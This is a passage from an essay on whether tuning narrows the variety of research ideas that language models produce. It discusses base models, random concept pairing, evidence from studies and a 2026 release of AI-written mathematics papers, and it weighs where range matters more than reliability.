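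The essay *LLM Daydreaming* proposes a simpler method, in which a program would repeatedly pick two concepts at random, have a model look for a connection, and have a second model judge the result. Good ideas would go back into the pool of concepts. Random pairs are often far apart, so the generating model doesn't need flat associations to reach distant concepts. Most pairs would produce nothing useful, and the search could cost up to twenty times as much as ordinary use, though this figure is a guess.

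The judge is the doubtful part of this plan. In the 2024 study, the best automatic judge agreed with experts 53% of the time about which ideas were good, where guessing would give 50%. Newer models may judge better, but the experts agreed with one another only 56% of the time, so a judge had little agreement to learn from. Training offers another route. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a model with a separate "diverse mode" for tasks such as proposing research.

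### Base models as research partners

If tuning makes ideas more uniform, researchers could use base models instead. "Cyborgism", a 2023 proposal by Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus, recommended this for research on AI alignment. In the proposed method, a base model generates several continuations of a person's draft, the person keeps the most promising one, and the process repeats.

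This arrangement makes good use of an erratic model. With five continuations at each of twenty steps, a person reads a hundred short passages but chooses among about 95 trillion possible drafts, and discards any nonsense at the step where it appears. The person also decides where the research goes, which was a large part of the proposal's appeal to people worried about handing alignment research over to AI.

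A more recent essay, *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, suggests using a copy of the model saved partway through training. It holds that the main problem with finished models is probably reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Besides narrowing a model's ideas, this training typically gives "I don't know" the same zero reward as a wrong answer, so the model learns to guess. OpenAI's o3 made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor o1. Guessing could do real damage in philosophy, where the right response is often that the question is confused.

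The essay is probably wrong, though, about which training stage narrows a model's range. In the stage comparisons of Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, most of the narrowing came with supervised fine-tuning and little with the last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A copy saved just before reinforcement learning would therefore offer little extra range, and a researcher who wants range would have to go back to the base model. The essay's argument about guessing doesn't depend on this and may still be right.

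The usual reply is that base models are hard to direct and often wrong. The only base model that Murthy and colleagues tried gave too many invalid answers even when naming colours. Research also involves keeping a long argument consistent, checking its steps and summarising what others have found. The essay concedes that these abilities come largely from the same training that may narrow a model's output, and it suggests using different models to generate ideas and to criticise them.

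Reading time limits what a base model can contribute. Reviewers in the 2024 study spent about 32 minutes on each proposal. If one in fifty of a base model's proposals were worth pursuing, a reviewer would need about 27 hours to review all fifty and might still not recognise the good one. Picking between short continuations is quicker, but it favours ideas that look good within a sentence or two.

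As of early December 2026, no published study appears to compare research ideas from a base model with those from its own tuned version. The closest study, *Sparks of Science* (2025), compared two 8-billion-parameter Llama models with and without extra training on scientific hypotheses. The versions with the extra training won 74% to 86% of comparisons on feasibility, and the versions without it won 54% to 86% on novelty. One would expect this trade-off from tuning, but the extra training taught the models to write hypotheses and involved no preference tuning.

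The missing comparison would be fairly easy to set up. A researcher could give the earlier works from Chen and colleagues' collection to every public stage of Olmo 3, along with a few real ideas as examples so that the base model produces ideas too. If the problems called for ideas that a computer can test, such as small changes to a training procedure, the researcher could run the proposals and count how many different ones work.

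### The mathematics of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems in mathematics and related subjects. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dent (2026) noted in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent.

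*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete computer-checkable proofs accompany 42% of them. Each result took about three hours of the computing available to an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscriber. Only 21% were counterexamples, so most of the work was general argument rather than searching for one odd object.

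Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* of the "clever new ideas" in the papers and expects mathematicians who understand them to do new things with them. The unreleased model follows instructions, so it has almost certainly had training beyond text prediction. That training did not stop it from finding arguments that specialists had missed, which suggests that tuned models can do more than rearrange familiar ideas.

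The record is less informative about the model's range, because the problems supplied much of the variety. Four thousand questions from many branches of mathematics will produce varied work even if the model approaches each one in its usual way, much as the dilemmas did in Nair and Wang's study of moral arguments. To measure the model's own range, researchers would have to ask it many times which questions mathematicians should work on next, and compare its answers with mathematicians' own answers. They could also check whether the 722 manuscripts rely on fewer techniques than human proofs of similar results.

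Outsiders also cannot tell what tuning contributed, because OpenAI has not published how it trained the model, and Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the results. The roughly 3,600 problems without a posted result may be harder, or the model may have kept trying the same few approaches on them.

Repeated attempts could help to separate these explanations. Suppose one model solves the same 10 of 100 problems every time, while another has a 10% chance per attempt on each of 40 problems. The second model would solve about 4 problems with one attempt at each, but about 35 with twenty. In some experiments on mathematics and programming, base models have similarly overtaken versions trained on checkable answers when both get many attempts, though other researchers dispute how general this pattern is. A proof checker makes the extra attempts practical because nobody has to read the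 failed ones.

Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics from their criticism because a proof assistant accepts a proof or reports an error within seconds, whereas making a new battery material can take months and produce a result that is hard to interpret.

### When a whole field asks the same models

If models suggest the same ideas to many laboratories, a field can end up exploring fewer directions, even if no single laboratory is harmed. Suppose a hundred laboratories each choose one direction to pursue. If they choose independently from fifty equally likely directions, they will cover about 43 of them. If they all use models that propose the same four, they will cover only four. Each laboratory may even have a better project than it would have thought of alone, but 46 directions will go unexplored. The overlap has some value because several teams would check the same result, but there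 would be an average of 25 teams per direction, more than all but a few fields need.

The largest study of whole fields is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024). It covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, of which about 311,000 used AI. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. But samples of AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely in an embedding space than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, which the researchers interpret as crowding around popular topics rather than the growth of new fields.

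This is weak evidence about chat models. Most of the papers date from before language models became common, and many used older methods such as support vector machines. Hao and colleagues found that AI research concentrates in areas where data is plentiful, a pattern unrelated to how developers tune chatbots. They report similar results for the most recent years but call those results preliminary, and say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

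Part of the 4.63% may also come from the vocabulary that papers share when they use the same method. Terms such as "neural network" in the abstracts could bring AI papers closer together in the embedding space whatever they study. Comparing them with papers that share some other method, such as electron microscopy, would show how much of the difference is particular to AI. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so the study can't show that any field as a whole has become narrower.

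Evidence on whether chat models narrow the range of research projects would have to come from fields where some researchers use them to choose projects and others don't. The risk is plausible without such evidence, because Bisht and colleagues gained little variety by asking ten models, but its size is unknown. Researchers also reject and change what a model suggests, and their different backgrounds may restore much of the variety.

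### Where range matters and where reliability does

A wide range of ideas matters most when researchers choose a question and list possible explanations. They can't see which ideas are missing at that point, and careful work later won't recover them. A single team may do well with a short list of good options, so narrower output mainly hurts the field as a whole. Base models, random pairs of concepts and searches like the one in *Alien Science* are worth trying at this stage, since researchers lose only the time it takes to reject a bad suggestion.

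Varied attempts also help in the search for a proof or a program, provided that a checker can test each one. Without a checker, reliability matters more, because each wrong answer wastes a person's time or a laboratory's materials. Reliability matters even more when a model runs experiments, analyses data or summarises the literature. In that work, different answers to the same question usually mean that at least one is wrong, so the uniformity that tuning brings is often an advantage.

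Choosing which ideas to pursue also requires reliability, but it can remove the variety produced in earlier steps. If a base model proposes a hundred varied ideas and a tuned model that favors familiar ones keeps ten, those ten may resemble what the tuned model would have proposed itself. Human reviewers have a different weakness. In the 2024 study, their overall ratings correlated strongly with novelty but barely with feasibility, which may help explain why so many of the model's ideas disappointed in practice. A research group that uses a model to screen ideas could read a random tenth of the rejected ones to see what kinds of ideas the screening removes.
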